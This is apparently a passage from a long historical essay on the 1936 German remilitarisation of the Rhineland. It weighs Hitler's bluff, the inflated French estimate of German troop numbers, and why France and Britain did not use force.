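Goebbels's diary is better evidence of the mood, because he wrote it at the time. In an entry probably written on Sunday, 8 March, he noted that France was taking the matter to the League and would therefore not act, which was "the main thing", and that Hitler was overjoyed. But that evening the French prime minister, Sarraut, gave a defiant radio address. François-Poncet reported the next day that the speech seemed to have surprised and worried the leaders in Berlin, and that the morning papers had shortened it or left it out. So Hitler may well have had two bad days, interrupted by a few hours of relief.

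None of this shows that the troops had orders to withdraw. In both versions of the remark, Hitler described what a French advance would have forced him to do, without mentioning an order. If he meant it, he thought his forces were too weak to avoid a retreat, and a defeated army has to retreat whatever its orders. The remark may still show how willing he was to give way, but Schmidt and Schuschnigg heard it after the danger had passed, and nobody recorded him saying it to the generals who would have had to carry out the retreat.

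### Blomberg's alarm

Some days after the march, Blomberg lost his nerve and proposed withdrawing the troops from Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken. Watt connects this with a telegram from the German service attachés in London, who put the chances of war and peace at about even. He thinks the telegram "most probably" arrived around Friday, 13 March, while the Locarno powers were negotiating in London.

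Giro mentions the same telegram, but elsewhere he says Blomberg wanted to withdraw the battalions as soon as General Gamelin, the French chief of staff, moved thirteen divisions to reinforce the Maginot Line. The proposal could therefore have come earlier, since the German generals knew about the French build-up by 12 March, when François-Poncet reported that Fritsch was astonished to see ten French divisions facing only three German ones. Blomberg may have panicked twice, or the French divisions may already have alarmed him before the telegram arrived. The later date seems more likely because Watt and Giro both link the proposal to the telegram, but neither establishes the exact day.

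If Watt's date is right, the episode fell well outside Hitler's 48 hours. Germany was also conceding very little in the negotiations at the time. On 12 March the German ambassador in London told Eden that Germany would not discuss anything affecting its sovereignty in the Rhineland. Eden could get only a promise not to reinforce the garrisons or station troops near the frontier, provided France and Belgium promised the same.

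According to Watt, Hitler ignored Blomberg, his war minister, and declared in Munich on the 14th that he was following his path "with the assurance of a sleepwalker". Giro adds that Hitler later complained of Blomberg's weak nerves.

Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, the military attaché in London, gave a different account in his memoirs. He wrote that Hitler raged and seemed to want to evacuate until Neurath, with what Geyr called thick-skinned Swabian calm, settled the matter by saying in dialect that they were in now and would stay in. Geyr admitted that he knew this only from hearsay. Kordt tells a related story about a foreign ministry official who lost his job for hinting that Neurath had been braver than Hitler on the night after the march. Both anecdotes may come from the same office gossip. Neurath's calm is believable, since he seems to have expected all along that France would not fight,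 but there is no first-hand evidence that he had to talk Hitler out of a retreat.

Blomberg's panic counts against the claim that the troops had orders to withdraw at any sign of French force. Under such orders, they should have begun leaving once 13 French divisions moved up to the border. Instead, the war minister had to propose a retreat, and Hitler overruled him. Even that proposal covered only three of the 19 infantry battalions and would have left the rest in their garrisons in the zone. The episode does not show what would have happened if the French had crossed the border, because they never did.

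### In what sense it was a bluff

Whether the march was a bluff depends on how far Germany's claims exceeded its intentions. In public, Germany ruled out withdrawal. Hitler told the Reichstag on 7 March that he would not retreat before any power or force, and would rather go under with honour than capitulate. Three days later François-Poncet reported that even the cautious *Frankfurter Zeitung* was writing that no German could consider withdrawing even for a second and that sanctions would end in catastrophe. He thought the government had prompted this to put pressure on the British, though "not without sincerity". Fritsch, too, said that a French advance into Germany would make war unavoidable, but by then he could see that France was unlikely to advance.

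Germany meant its troops to shoot if attacked. Paragraph 7 refers them to their battle orders, and the instructions of 2 and 3 March required them to resist an attack. French soldiers crossing the border near Saarbrücken would have met a small German force with orders to delay them.

Germany was bluffing about how much of the zone it would defend to the end. Hitler swore never to retreat, but the army planned to give up Aachen, Trier, Saarbrücken and most of the land west of the Rhine if the French pressed hard enough. Hitler later told Schmidt that his forces were not enough even for moderate resistance. If he already believed this at the time, his talk of going under with honour was also a bluff about their strength.

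It is harder to say whether Hitler was bluffing about his own resolve, and he may not have known himself what he would do if the French came. Giro leaves the question open. He finds it hard to imagine the Germans giving up the whole zone without serious resistance, and thinks it more likely that the western battalions and the armed police would have fallen back slowly to the Rhine while the army held the eastern strip. The written plans also suggest this, but Hitler could have changed them at short notice. He had wavered two days before the march, when he could still have called it off with little embarrassment. Once his troops were across the Rhine, he could not withdraw them without a public defeat, and when Blomberg urged him to pull back even three battalions, he refused.

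## The French overestimate of German strength

By the evening of 7 March 1936, French intelligence had put the number of German "effectives" in the Rhineland at 265,000. Watt gives the real number as about 35,000, including the armed police, which would make the French figure about seven and a half times too large. Watt explains that the French had also counted the members of every Nazi party organization in the region.

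The French overestimate probably came from how they decided who counted as a soldier, more than from a shortage of spies. The French army's Service de Renseignement ran agents and collected reports, and the Deuxième Bureau, the intelligence section of the general staff, judged what the reports meant. According to AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence officers, a Colonel Lainey argued in 1932 and 1933 for more collecting posts along the frontiers, and one result was a new office in Lille.

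### Who the 265,000 were

Many men in Nazi Germany wore uniforms but were not soldiers. The SA, or storm troopers, was the party's mass paramilitary organization. The SS was smaller and more select, and only part of it lived in barracks. Young men did a term in the Labour Service, mostly digging and building, before their military service. Lesser bodies included the Austrian Legion, made up of Nazis who had fled Austria, and the NSKK, which Parker describes as a volunteer motorcycle corps.

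Watt does not say how many of each the French counted. The closest thing to a breakdown is a report of 14 March by the diplomatic correspondent of London's *Daily Telegraph*, which survives in Papers Past's *STRONG FORCES*, a New Zealand newspaper article. He called his list a new and more accurate estimate that had influenced British ministers, and attributed it only to "reliable sources". It comes to almost 220,000 men but leaves out the armed state police, whom the French military attaché put at about 30,000. Adding them brings the total to nearly 250,000, so the Deuxième Bureau may well have counted in much the same way. The table below is a reconstruction on that assumption, not the French army's own list.

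| Category | Men | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Regular army | 30,000 | *Daily Telegraph* |
| Armed state police | 30,000 | French military attaché |
| Labour Service | 30,000 | *Daily Telegraph* |
| SA | 150,000 | *Daily Telegraph* |
| Austrian Legion | 8,000–10,000 | *Daily Telegraph* |
| SS, motor corps and others | 15,000–17,000 | What remains of the 265,000 |

In this reconstruction, about 205,000 of the 265,000 men the French counted were neither soldiers nor armed police. Their share of the error depends on the true size of the German force. If it was 20,000 regulars and 15,000 police, the French estimate was about 230,000 too high. The 205,000 account for nine-tenths of that, and an overcount of soldiers and police accounts for the other 25,000. Some books instead have 35,000 regulars joining 30,000 police. In that case the French slightly undercounted the soldiers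 and police, and the whole overestimate came from treating party members and labourers as troops.

The *Telegraph*'s numbers are believable as a count of members. The German embassy in London stated that the Rhineland held a fifth of Germany's people. In an account of the French army, the French general Tournès (1936) put Germany's Labour Service at 200,000 men. A fifth of that is 40,000, not far from the newspaper's 30,000. According to Papers Past's *MILITARY STRENGTH*, another French general, Debeney, had counted a million storm troopers in December 1933. A fifth of those would be 200,000, against the newspaper's 150,000, although the SA's membership had changed since 1933. So most of these men probably existed and lived in the region, though they were not an army.

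The speed of the French estimate also suggests that French intelligence added up organizations it already had on file. On the morning of the march, it was still passing on reports that gave the wrong date for the operation, and it could hardly have counted a quarter of a million new arrivals by nightfall.

The French had reason to count some of these men. Some were soldiers in disguise, and others joined the army within weeks as it grew to about 100,000. Before Hitler came to power, German staff officers had also planned to arm the storm troopers against a French advance, so a French officer could reasonably expect them to carry rifles.

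But armed men are not equivalent to trained battalions with artillery, transport and officers who have worked together. Sources disagree about whether the Labour Service had military training. The *Telegraph*'s correspondent wrote that its men were trained for military work and were reportedly receiving arms. Raúl M, in *Rhineland Occupation*, a discussion on a military history forum, cites a German book as evidence that the Labour Service had no military training and that the SS in barracks numbered only 6,000. A forum post is weak evidence, but even the army's expanded force of 100,000 was less than two-fifths of the French figure.

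### Where the other totals come from

Other writers give totals between 30,000 and 65,000, several of which the U.S. Army Military History Institute traces to particular books. Churchill wrote in his war memoirs that 35,000 troops crossed the boundary. In 1943, the American historians Haines and Hoffman counted 35,000 regulars and some 30,000 "special police", whereas Watt's total of 35,000 includes both regulars and police.

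The American journalist William Shirer wrote in his diary for 7 March that four divisions, about 50,000 men, had entered the Rhineland. In his 1960 history of Nazi Germany, he wrote that Allied intelligence had estimated three divisions, or 35,000 men, on that day. If French intelligence was among the Allied services he meant, that estimate contradicts the figure of 265,000. The 35,000 may have covered only the troops who marched in, and the 265,000 everybody in uniform.

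The lowest figures came from the German government. According to Shirer's diary, François-Poncet complained that the German foreign ministry had lied to him three times that day about the numbers. The Germans first announced 2,000 men, and later 9,500 with thirteen detachments of artillery. A week later their London embassy put the force at 36,500, including organized police, said it had no armoured units or bombers, and called it "symbolic". When a member of the House of Commons asked on 24 March what the Foreign Office knew about the German forces, the reply, recorded in Hansard (1936), repeated the embassy's figure.

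| Total | Who gave it, and for what | French figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | German foreign ministry, 7 March | 28 |
| 30,000 | The French writer Benoist-Méchin, for the regular battalions | 8.8 |
| 35,000 | Churchill, for troops; Watt, for troops and police | 7.6 |
| 36,500 | German embassy in London, for troops and police | 7.3 |
| 50,000 | Shirer's diary, for four divisions | 5.3 |
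| 65,000 | Haines and Hoffman, for troops and police | 4.1 |

The French estimate was four times too high even by the largest of these totals. The embassy's figure may be too low, since it includes only about 6,500 police if 30,000 regular soldiers marched in.

### What French intelligence got right

French intelligence judged German aims more accurately than German numbers. During the 1920s the Deuxième Bureau reported that Germany was breaking the Versailles arms limits with Soviet help. According to Irvine's (2000) review of *France and the Nazi Menace* (2000), its author, the British historian Peter Jackson, found that from 1933 the intelligence services judged Germany's long-term intentions with remarkable accuracy. The politician Édouard Daladier and Ambassador François-Poncet, by contrast, at first thought that Hitler wanted much the same as earlier German governments.

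Jackson attributes this partly to the analysts' belief that Germans were warlike and highly efficient, and to their habit of giving most weight to the worst case. With Hitler in power, people who expected the worst of German intentions were usually right, but the same habit misled the analysts about what the German army could do immediately.

The French could list the German army's divisions and other units quite precisely, but they could not tell a division that was ready to fight from one that existed mostly on paper and lacked modern weapons. Until 1939 they were so convinced of German efficiency that they failed to see how badly shortages of labour and raw materials were slowing German rearmament. Their estimates of modern German aircraft were badly wrong year after year.

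The French had also expected the march, though not its date. Flandin took Germany's January press campaign against Anglo-French staff talks as a sign that a move was imminent, and members of the cabinet pressed the army to study possible responses. In February the Belgian ambassador asked Flandin what France would do if Germany answered the Soviet treaty by denouncing Locarno and taking military measures, according to Papers Past's *FRENCH RUMOURS DENIED*. The *Manchester Guardian*'s Paris correspondent, reprinted that month in Papers Past's *RHINELAND ZONE*, wrote that the French knew the zone could not be "eternal" but badly wanted to keep it for the next few years. The intelligence services therefore deserve only modest credit for expecting the move, since any careful newspaper reader expected it too.

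In early April the Deuxième Bureau wrote a wide-ranging note on the military consequences of Germany's renunciation of Locarno. In it the Bureau assessed what France had lost, whereas the count of 7 March concerned how many men a French force would meet. The loss of the zone mattered to France whether 35,000 Germans had entered it or 265,000. *French military intelligence responds to the German remilitarisation of the Rhineland, 1936* (Jackson and Alexander, 2008) covers the Bureau's response to the crisis.

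### The whole German army

French officers also estimated the strength of the German army as a whole, and an officer could be badly wrong about the Rhineland but roughly right about Germany. Tournès estimated that Germany had ten army corps at the end of 1935, with about 480,000 men in 24 infantry divisions, three mechanized divisions and two cavalry divisions. He added about 550,000 men in the armed police and the SS, whom he called "other regular forces", and 200,000 in the Labour Service, for a total of 1.23 million.

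Parker estimates that the German army had 800,000 troops available in the autumn of 1935, many of them insufficiently trained, and no trained reserves. Tournès's figure for the army proper was well below that, while his overall total was about one and a half times Parker's. Both differ from Parker's figure by far less than the sevenfold error in the Rhineland.

Both errors could nevertheless have come from the same habit of counting auxiliaries as soldiers. Nationally, Germany had hundreds of thousands of real soldiers, so adding police and labourers roughly doubled or tripled the total. The Rhineland had no regular garrison until the morning of 7 March, so there the auxiliaries outnumbered the soldiers several times over. Debeney counted in a similar way in December 1933. He reached 2.7 million for all Germany by adding the storm troopers, the police and 1.3 million veterans under forty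 to a regular army of only 140,000. But he was estimating how many men Germany could draw on, not how many could fight the next day.

The national estimates were weaker on timing and quality. Tournès thought Germany would probably have its full 36 divisions and 700,000 men by the end of 1936, while Temperley, the British general, thought it would take about two years. Tournès compared those 700,000 men with a French home army of about 340,000, which made France appear outnumbered two to one by an army Germany had not finished raising. He did expect French reserves, troops from North Africa and allies to arrive later, behind the frontier fortifications.

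General Gamelin had reason to care more about this larger comparison than about the zone. The *couverture*, the partial mobilization he requested on 7 March, would have produced about 750,000 men, nearly three times even the inflated estimate for the Rhineland. If he doubted that France could win, he must have been thinking of the rest of the German army as well, or of what French troops could do outside their fortifications.

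### A sincere error or a useful one

A high estimate of German troop numbers was useful to several groups. The French general staff could cite it to refuse a quick advance with the troops at hand and to argue for a bigger budget, and ministers who did not want to march could cite it too. According to the *Telegraph*'s correspondent, France was also pointing to the size of the German force while it pressed Britain and Belgium for a new pact with immediate staff talks. The estimate helped Hitler as well, by making the French more cautious.

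Germany had understated its numbers, so if the French believed their own estimate of 265,000, they had largely deceived themselves. Germany's lies about its strength may have contributed by giving them good reason to distrust any low figure from Berlin. The Australian historian Robert O'Neill, however, thought the estimate showed that Hitler's deception had worked.

The main evidence that the French overestimate was sincere is how the analysts worked. Debeney was already counting storm troopers in 1933, long before anyone needed an excuse for inaction in the Rhineland, and Jackson's account of the worst-case assumption fits the estimate of March 1936 well. Gamelin was also pessimistic in private. He claimed in his memoirs that he told the army's senior commanders on 9 March to hold themselves ready, but General Tony Albord, who was at the meeting, remembered what Parker summarizes as a "depressed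 and depressing" account of what the army could do. Albord's recollection damages Gamelin's credibility as a witness, but it also suggests that Gamelin was not pessimistic only in front of politicians.

According to Irvine, however, the French military deliberately inflated its assessments of German strength in 1934 because it hoped to "create a war psychosis" that would help its rearmament plans. The air force did get a much larger budget. Only the armed services collected and analysed intelligence in France, and ministers had learned to suspect that the reports were partly requests for money. The episode shows that French officers were capable of deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't show that they did it again in March 1936, for which Irvine's review mentions no similar admission.

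The order of events is stronger evidence that the estimate of 265,000 did not cause the refusal. The general staff had taken its position before any German regular troops had entered the zone. In Watt's account, army leaders were already stressing before the march that any action would require them to call up reserves and mobilize industry, and when the crisis came they had no plan for acting in the Rhineland. The service chiefs were discouraging again when the cabinet met at 10 a.m. on 7 March, hours before the estimate appears in Watt's narrative.

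Other historians also explain French inaction without relying on the estimate. Robert Young wrote in 1978 that France offered its forces to the League only if Britain and Italy did the same, and a lower count of Germans would not have met that condition. Schuker's *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (1986) draws on French primary sources and stresses economic constraints and the army's own analysis, which may have included the inflated figure. German History in Documents and Images gives the overestimate more weight, listing it with the wish for British support as a reason France did not act.

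Jackson, in Irvine's summary, doubts that intelligence made much difference to French diplomacy in these years. He also says that intelligence services tend to tell governments what they think the governments want to hear. French estimates of German strength became more realistic in 1939, when French leaders had become more willing to resist Germany. Jackson thinks the new resolve was partly responsible, although Germany's economic problems had also become easier to see.

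Officers who already expected the worst could include the storm troopers (SA) in their total in good faith, and those who did not want to march had little reason to check it, so the overestimate can be explained without deciding whether the general staff was fooled or lied. They had evidence against the total by 12 March, when Ambassador François-Poncet reported that the French divisions at the border faced only three German ones. Three divisions would not have amounted to 265,000 men, but an officer who counted the SA could have accepted the report without changing his total.

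## Why France and Britain did not use force

The French cabinet discussed the German march four times between Saturday, 7 March 1936, and the following Tuesday. It did not order an advance at any of these meetings, but it apparently never ruled one out.

The ministers' own accounts of what they said are unreliable. Huang (1973), in *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, warns that these accounts conflict and that the ministers wrote mainly to present themselves as advocates of action. Sakwa describes the memoirs of Flandin and General Gamelin as "buck-passing". He thinks those of Joseph Paul-Boncour, a minister committed to the League, are more accurate, though Paul-Boncour also wrote with hindsight. In Watt's reconstruction, the civilians called for action throughout and the military discouraged it. The civilians' memoirs may exaggerate this contrast, but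 they did not invent it, since the French army called a rapid thrust into the Rhineland "chimerical" in a memorandum of 28 March.

### Four meetings in Paris

At ten on Saturday morning, Georges Mandel demanded immediate mobilization. Watt considers him the strongest personality in the cabinet, but he was minister for posts and controlled no forces. The armed forces ministers were General Maurin (war), Déat (air) and Piétri (navy), according to a newsreel commentary kept by Learning on Screen, a British film archive. The three ministers brought their chiefs of staff, who were very discouraging. The meeting authorized Gamelin to take some preliminary measures, and he also asked for the recall of troops on leave and for the *couverture*, the partial mobilization.

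The cabinet met again at six that evening, without Mandel. The air force and navy representatives said they could do nothing without general mobilization, which those present seemed to agree would be disastrous for the economy. Gamelin said that the *couverture* was possible. The ministers could have ordered it, but they put off the decision.

By Sunday morning newspapers of both the right and the left had come out against action. Flandin urged the cabinet to act, then withdrew his arguments when the service ministers responded with what Watt calls "outspoken cynicism". Maurin reportedly said that mobilizing would damage morale, since it was obvious that nothing would follow. The cabinet decided to take the matter to the League. Later that day Flandin asked the United States for a statement that might strengthen British resolve. In his defiant broadcast that evening, Sarraut read a text the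 foreign ministry had prepared and promised not to leave Strasbourg under German guns.

On Tuesday Sarraut told the Chamber that France would accept arbitration but never a fait accompli, according to the newspaper report *French Stand* on Papers Past. The cabinet met at his house that evening, and Gamelin set out what the army would need. He was prepared to consider marching into the Saarland, the coal district on the French border that Germany had recovered in 1935. If the Germans resisted, he wanted to ask Belgium to let French troops cross its territory to reach the Rhineland plain. The foreign ministry insisted that France could do this only under the authority of the League or the Locarno guarantors, because otherwise it would look like the aggressor.

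Gamelin's plan would have given France a piece of German territory to bargain with but left the German garrisons on the Rhine in place. Its second stage depended on Belgium, which had just asked to end its formal staff contacts with France. The ministers also discussed a peaceful blockade, meaning one without a declaration of war, but the navy had said on Saturday that it could not act without general mobilization. Once again the ministers reached no positive decision.

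### The price of a first step

The French army had no force ready for a small operation. Even the first step, the *couverture*, meant putting about 750,000 men under arms. Parker explains that this was the last stage of readiness before general mobilization, meant to hold the frontier while the rest of the army assembled. Using it to attack would have made a later general mobilization more difficult. Parker thinks this would not have mattered in March 1936, but it mattered a great deal to a general who feared that a local clash would grow into a war.

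The army was partly responsible for this lack of choice, because it had never prepared a plan for the Rhineland. Maurin later told the politician Paul Reynaud that, after spending billions on the Maginot Line, France would be mad to advance in front of it on "Heaven knows what adventure". An army that believed this had little reason to prepare a force to march to Cologne.

Calling up reservists would also have put pressure on the currency. France kept the franc at a fixed value in gold until that autumn. If the government suddenly had to borrow for mobilization, it could expect people to exchange their francs for gold or foreign money, for fear of war or devaluation. France might therefore have had a financial crisis before any fighting began.

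The spring elections gave ministers another reason to hesitate, since mobilization would have sent many voters to the frontier. When Flandin drew up a French peace plan in April, Time's *Plan v Plan v Plan* described it as partly a "campaign document". But the elections cannot be the main reason for French inaction, because the civilians, who had to face the voters, argued for action, while the strongest opposition came from the generals and the service ministers. The elections may better explain why the civilians were, in Watt's phrase, "demanding but not insisting".

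### London asks for restraint

The British government never came close to supporting the use of force. On 5 March, two days before the Germans moved, the cabinet concluded that Germany would probably put garrisons into barracks, which was "hardly a flagrant aggression", and that neither Britain nor France would be willing to resist. On the morning of the 7th, Eden told the German ambassador that he regretted a "unilateral repudiation" of a treaty. Huang thinks Eden chose these words to avoid the treaty's term "flagrant breach".

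Eden then stressed to the French ambassador, Charles Corbin, the importance of Hitler's offers, especially the air pact and the return to the League, and insisted that France consult Britain before acting. The British embassy in Paris repeated this. According to Hansard (1936), Eden had proposed talks on an air pact to the German ambassador the day before the march, so Hitler was offering something Britain had just asked for.

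Eden explained his policy in a cabinet memorandum of 8 March, extracts of which appear in the document collection *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*. He recognized that Hitler would break any treaty, even one freely negotiated, once it became inconvenient and Germany was strong enough, but he still wanted as lasting a settlement as possible while Hitler was in the mood for one. Britain had been planning to give up the zone in negotiations, and Eden complained that Hitler had taken away a "useful bargaining counter". In another passage, quoted by Huang, he wrote that Britain had been prepared to contemplate the end of the zone and deplored only "the manner" of the German action.

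Eden wrote in his draft that Britain must "prevent" French military action. An official, apparently Orme Sargent, softened this to "discourage". Eden worried that France might act first, then hold Britain to its promise at Locarno and demand its help in turning the Germans out. In Brussels, General van Overstraeten, the Belgian king's aide-de-camp, noted in his diary that Belgium and Britain would have to follow if France marched. French ministers, however, were waiting for Britain to promise its support. They could not count on Locarno to secure it, because the treaty's wording gave London room to deny that the breach was flagrant.

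Eden was reassured because France was "not in the mood for a military adventure". Huang argues that the information reaching the Foreign Office showed only French willingness to resist, so French inaction cannot explain British inaction. Eden's memorandum contradicts this, because in it he noted with relief that Flandin had already said France would not act alone. Huang does have a point about how Eden used his evidence, since the memorandum left out the embassy's report that France had stopped military leave near the German border.

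### Weakness and sympathy for Germany

Britain could not have given France much military help. In January 1936 the Chiefs of Staff wrote that Britain might need an expeditionary force on the continent in about five years and would have to start preparing it at once. British planners wanted two months' notice before going to war. A June 1935 report had found that light bombers could not reach Germany from their home bases and that heavy bombers could barely reach it with 500 pounds of bombs. Even in late 1936, 268 of the army's 375 light and medium tanks were obsolete.

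British officials did not see economic sanctions as an easy alternative either. In 1935 a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main military planning body, warned that Germany would respond by defaulting on its debts, which could bring down British, Dutch and Swiss banks. Sanctions might also lead to war. On 8 March the War Office concluded that immediate military counter-action would have "disastrous results" and recommended promptly accepting whatever looked hopeful in the German offer.

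Huang thinks that military weakness was only part of the reason Britain did not use force, because British officials also believed that the demilitarized zone was unfair to Germany. As early as February 1935, the Committee of Imperial Defence predicted that if the Germans reoccupied the zone, many Britons would say Hitler was right and still more would call it none of their business. The belief that the zone was unfair helps explain why the War Office was enthusiastic about the proposals Hitler made when he marched in, since military weakness alone would not have required Britain to welcome them.

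On 9 March, British newspapers from the Labour *Daily Herald* to the Conservative *Morning Post* opposed action, and *The Times* headed its leading article "A chance to rebuild". Yet in the Peace Ballot of 1935, an unofficial poll organized by supporters of the League of Nations, 74 per cent of those who answered the question on military measures approved of using them against an aggressor if necessary. But many people did not see German troops entering German towns as aggression, and many supporters of collective action thought of it as a substitute for war.

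Eden's statement to the Commons that afternoon encouraged France to stay on its own side of the border. He said there was no reason to think that the German action threatened hostilities, according to Papers Past's *Mr Eden Speaks*. But he promised British help if Germany attacked France or Belgium while the powers considered the new situation. This made France more secure if it waited, but unlike Locarno, the promise did not cover the demilitarized zone, so it offered no help if French troops marched into the Rhineland.

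### Poland's double assurance

On 7 March the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the French ambassador, Léon Noël, that Poland would honour its engagements. Noël took this to mean that Poland would support France if it marched. But Beck told his colleague Jan Szembek that the German action was not a *casus foederis*, an event that obliges an ally to act. Watt thinks Beck was confident France would do nothing when he gave Noël this assurance.

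Beck could therefore claim to be a loyal ally without risking a quarrel with Germany. His two statements did not strictly contradict each other, because he could promise to honour the alliance while denying that it applied. A semi-official Polish communiqué soon afterwards more or less justified the German action. Noël protested to little effect. According to Czech documents that the Germans later published, Beck had written the communiqué as guidance for Polish diplomats and released it only when journalists pressed him for the Polish position.

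Nobody can be sure what Beck would have done if the French had marched. Noël's later memoirs do not settle the question, since Sakwa finds that they contradict Noël's own impression at the time of whether Beck and the Polish military leaders agreed about how France would react. Beck may not have decided, and he did not need to unless France acted.

France's other eastern partners were more encouraging, but they had little to offer. The Czechs pressed for action throughout Sunday. Nicolae Titulescu, the Rumanian foreign minister, said he would support any sanctions against Germany. He also drafted a joint declaration in which several eastern governments promised to uphold the treaties, but those governments later toned it down considerably. The Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, was openly angry, but he told the American ambassador that his country had no plans to act and would not break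 off its trade talks in Berlin.

### The bargain of 19 March

Eden and Lord Halifax, another senior minister, travelled to Paris on Monday evening and met the other Locarno powers the next morning. Flandin wanted what amounted to an ultimatum, with no negotiations until Germany withdrew. He seems to have suggested that France would intervene alone if necessary, though it preferred to work through the League. The suggestion did little to persuade Eden, who had written two days earlier that France would not act alone.

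The British could not agree to the ultimatum because their cabinet's instructions did not allow it. They suggested waiting for the League Council and holding its meeting in London. Eden later told the Commons, according to Hansard, that London was chosen for "convenience and expedition". According to Watt, however, the British considered London saner and less hysterical than Paris.

In London, Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, told Flandin that the public would not support sanctions. Lord Lothian, a Liberal peer, remarked that the Germans were only going into "their own back garden". According to Flandin, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, said that Britain was in no state to go to war and could not accept any policy that risked it. Watt is unsure whether Baldwin said this, but thinks it described the British position well. Baldwin was also under strong pressure from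 representatives of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the empire such as Canada and Australia.

The Belgian prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, proposed a compromise in which Germany would make a symbolic withdrawal, the powers would hold a conference on Hitler's plans, and Britain would permanently guarantee the French and Belgian frontiers. Flandin still told the League Council on 14 March that France was entitled to take "brutal" measures, but added that it was holding back to avoid making matters worse. By then he was asking the Council only to recognize the violation and provide the help the treaty promised.

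On 19 March the Council found that Germany had broken its obligations, with only the German delegate dissenting. France, Belgium, Britain and Italy agreed on proposals that would mostly apply while they negotiated a new settlement:

- Germany would take its complaint about the Soviet treaty to the international court at The Hague.
- An international force, including British and Italian troops, would occupy a narrow strip on the German side of the French and Belgian borders.
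- Germany would send no more troops into the zone and build no fortifications there, while France and Belgium would not reinforce their own side.
- The general staffs of the guarantor powers would hold talks with those of France and Belgium.
- Britain and Italy would write to France and Belgium, explaining what they would do if the negotiations failed.

Germany promptly rejected the international force. The staff talks went ahead, but the British could promise only two divisions within fifteen days of the outbreak of war. According to Papers Past, Eden assured the Commons on 26 March that the talks applied only to unprovoked aggression and that Britain had taken on "no new commitment".

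Flandin later argued that a French government could have used the agreement to make Germany withdraw and to oblige Britain to intervene. Eden's assurances make this hard to believe. France had gained only a small British contribution to its defence, and the German garrisons were still in the Rhineland.

### How likely was resistance?

France could either march into the Rhineland or accept the loss of the demilitarized zone. Suppose marching does France harm *m* even if the Germans leave at once, because of the mobilization, the run on the franc and the quarrel with Britain. If the Germans resist, the fighting adds harm *F*. Accepting the loss of the zone does harm *L*, including any damage to French alliances. If the Germans resist with probability *p*, and a march always restores the zone in the end, the expected harm from marching is *m* + *pF*. France does better by marching if this is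 less than *L*, which is true when *p* is below (*L* − *m*) / *F*.

In a purely illustrative example, losing the demilitarized zone would do France 30 units of harm, marching in unopposed would do 5, and fighting would add another 100. France should then march if it puts the chance of German resistance below 25 per cent.

| Illustrative case | Loss *L* | March *m* | Fighting *F* | March if *p* is below |
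|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30 | 5 | 100 | 25% |
| Inflated troop count | 30 | 5 | 250 | 10% |
| Expensive mobilization | 30 | 20 | 100 | 10% |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 250 | 4% |
| Zone already written off | 10 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

An inflated troop count makes the fighting look more damaging. If it raises *F* from 100 to 250, a minister who puts the chance of resistance at 20 per cent should change his mind. On the starting assumptions he expects a loss of 25 from the march, which is less than the loss of the zone, but with the inflated count he expects a loss of 55. The count may also raise *p* by making him think that a larger force is more likely to resist.

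Expensive mobilization lowers the threshold just as far, even if France makes no mistake about the Germans. If *m* is higher than *L*, France should not act even if it is certain that the Germans will retreat. This explanation fits the record better, since the army's demands came before the inflated count.

The calculation treats resistance as a single event, although it could mean a few days of delaying action or a general war. German orders made some shooting likely, so a minister who knew of them might have put *p* close to 100 per cent. Even then, on the starting assumptions, he should have ordered the army to march if he expected the loss from fighting to be less than 25. The French therefore needed to know how far the fighting would spread, and a report of 265,000 German troops made a short fight harder to imagine.

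### Rival explanations

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that Britain used appeasement mainly to buy time. They define appeasement as a strategy of sustained, one-sided concessions to avoid war, at least in the short term. A government may use it to settle grievances, to calm a lesser threat while it deals with a greater one, or to gain time for rearming and finding allies. By the time of the crisis, they argue, British leaders thought the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour but expected rearmament to reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

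The argument that British leaders were buying time, and did not expect appeasement to prevent an eventual war, explains the military advice well but the ministers' hopes less well. The Chiefs of Staff's advice about a force for use in five years' time supports it, as does Eden's distrust of Hitler's signature. But Eden also wanted an "enduring" settlement, which sounds more like settling grievances. Duff Cooper, the war secretary, recalled Chamberlain arguing that Hitler and Mussolini must be sensible men who could not want war, and that he could come to terms with them if he controlled foreign policy. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that Britain was only buying time.

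The desire to buy time also does not explain France's inaction well. A state gains by waiting only if it expects to be relatively stronger later, and Temperley expected France to be relatively weaker. A delay that suited British rearmament could therefore leave France facing a harder war.

Historians disagree mainly about whether French leaders were unable or unwilling to act. Schuker emphasizes economic constraints and the army's own analysis, which explain why France could not make a quick and limited move. Watt thinks weakness had become "embedded in the national will". In his view, the League gave the cabinet a reason to postpone a decision that would have exposed the split between the civilians and the military, but did not prevent the cabinet from acting.

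Explaining France's inaction by a lack of will can easily become circular if the inaction is the only evidence. Watt has better evidence: the army failed to make a plan when ministers asked for one, and the cabinet did not order the *couverture* even after Gamelin had called it possible. Financial problems and the shortage of ready troops made action difficult but not impossible.

Jean Zay, a French politician who served in later cabinets, blamed Flandin. In his experience, a determined minister always got his way on matters within his own department, and a cabinet never decided anything that the responsible minister had not proposed. "M. Flandin proposed nothing," he wrote. This is a little unfair, because Flandin did argue for action on Sunday, though he dropped the argument when the service ministers objected. Parker thinks Sarraut alone might not have secured a firm decision, but probably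 could have with a less faint-hearted Flandin. Flandin had already weakened his own position on Saturday by telling the British ambassador, before the cabinet had decided anything, that France would act together with the other Locarno powers.

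## Whether French resistance would have succeeded

In 1946 Churchill claimed that no war in history would have been easier to prevent than the Second World War, and that it could have been prevented without firing a shot. The American journalist Shirer applied the idea to the Rhineland in his 1960 history, calling March 1936 the democracies' last chance to halt Germany "without the risk of a serious war" and bring Hitler down. Grossman quotes him at length in *When Hitler Could Have Been Overthrown*. In 1973 Huang wrote that historians agreed "without exception" that resistance might have spared the world the later catastrophe.

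Churchill was speaking with hindsight. According to New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016), an article by the American political scientist Scott Silverstone, neither Churchill nor any other British politician of stature called for backing France in a war against Germany in March 1936. The claim could still be true, since people can miss a good opportunity, but Churchill's later certainty is not evidence for it.

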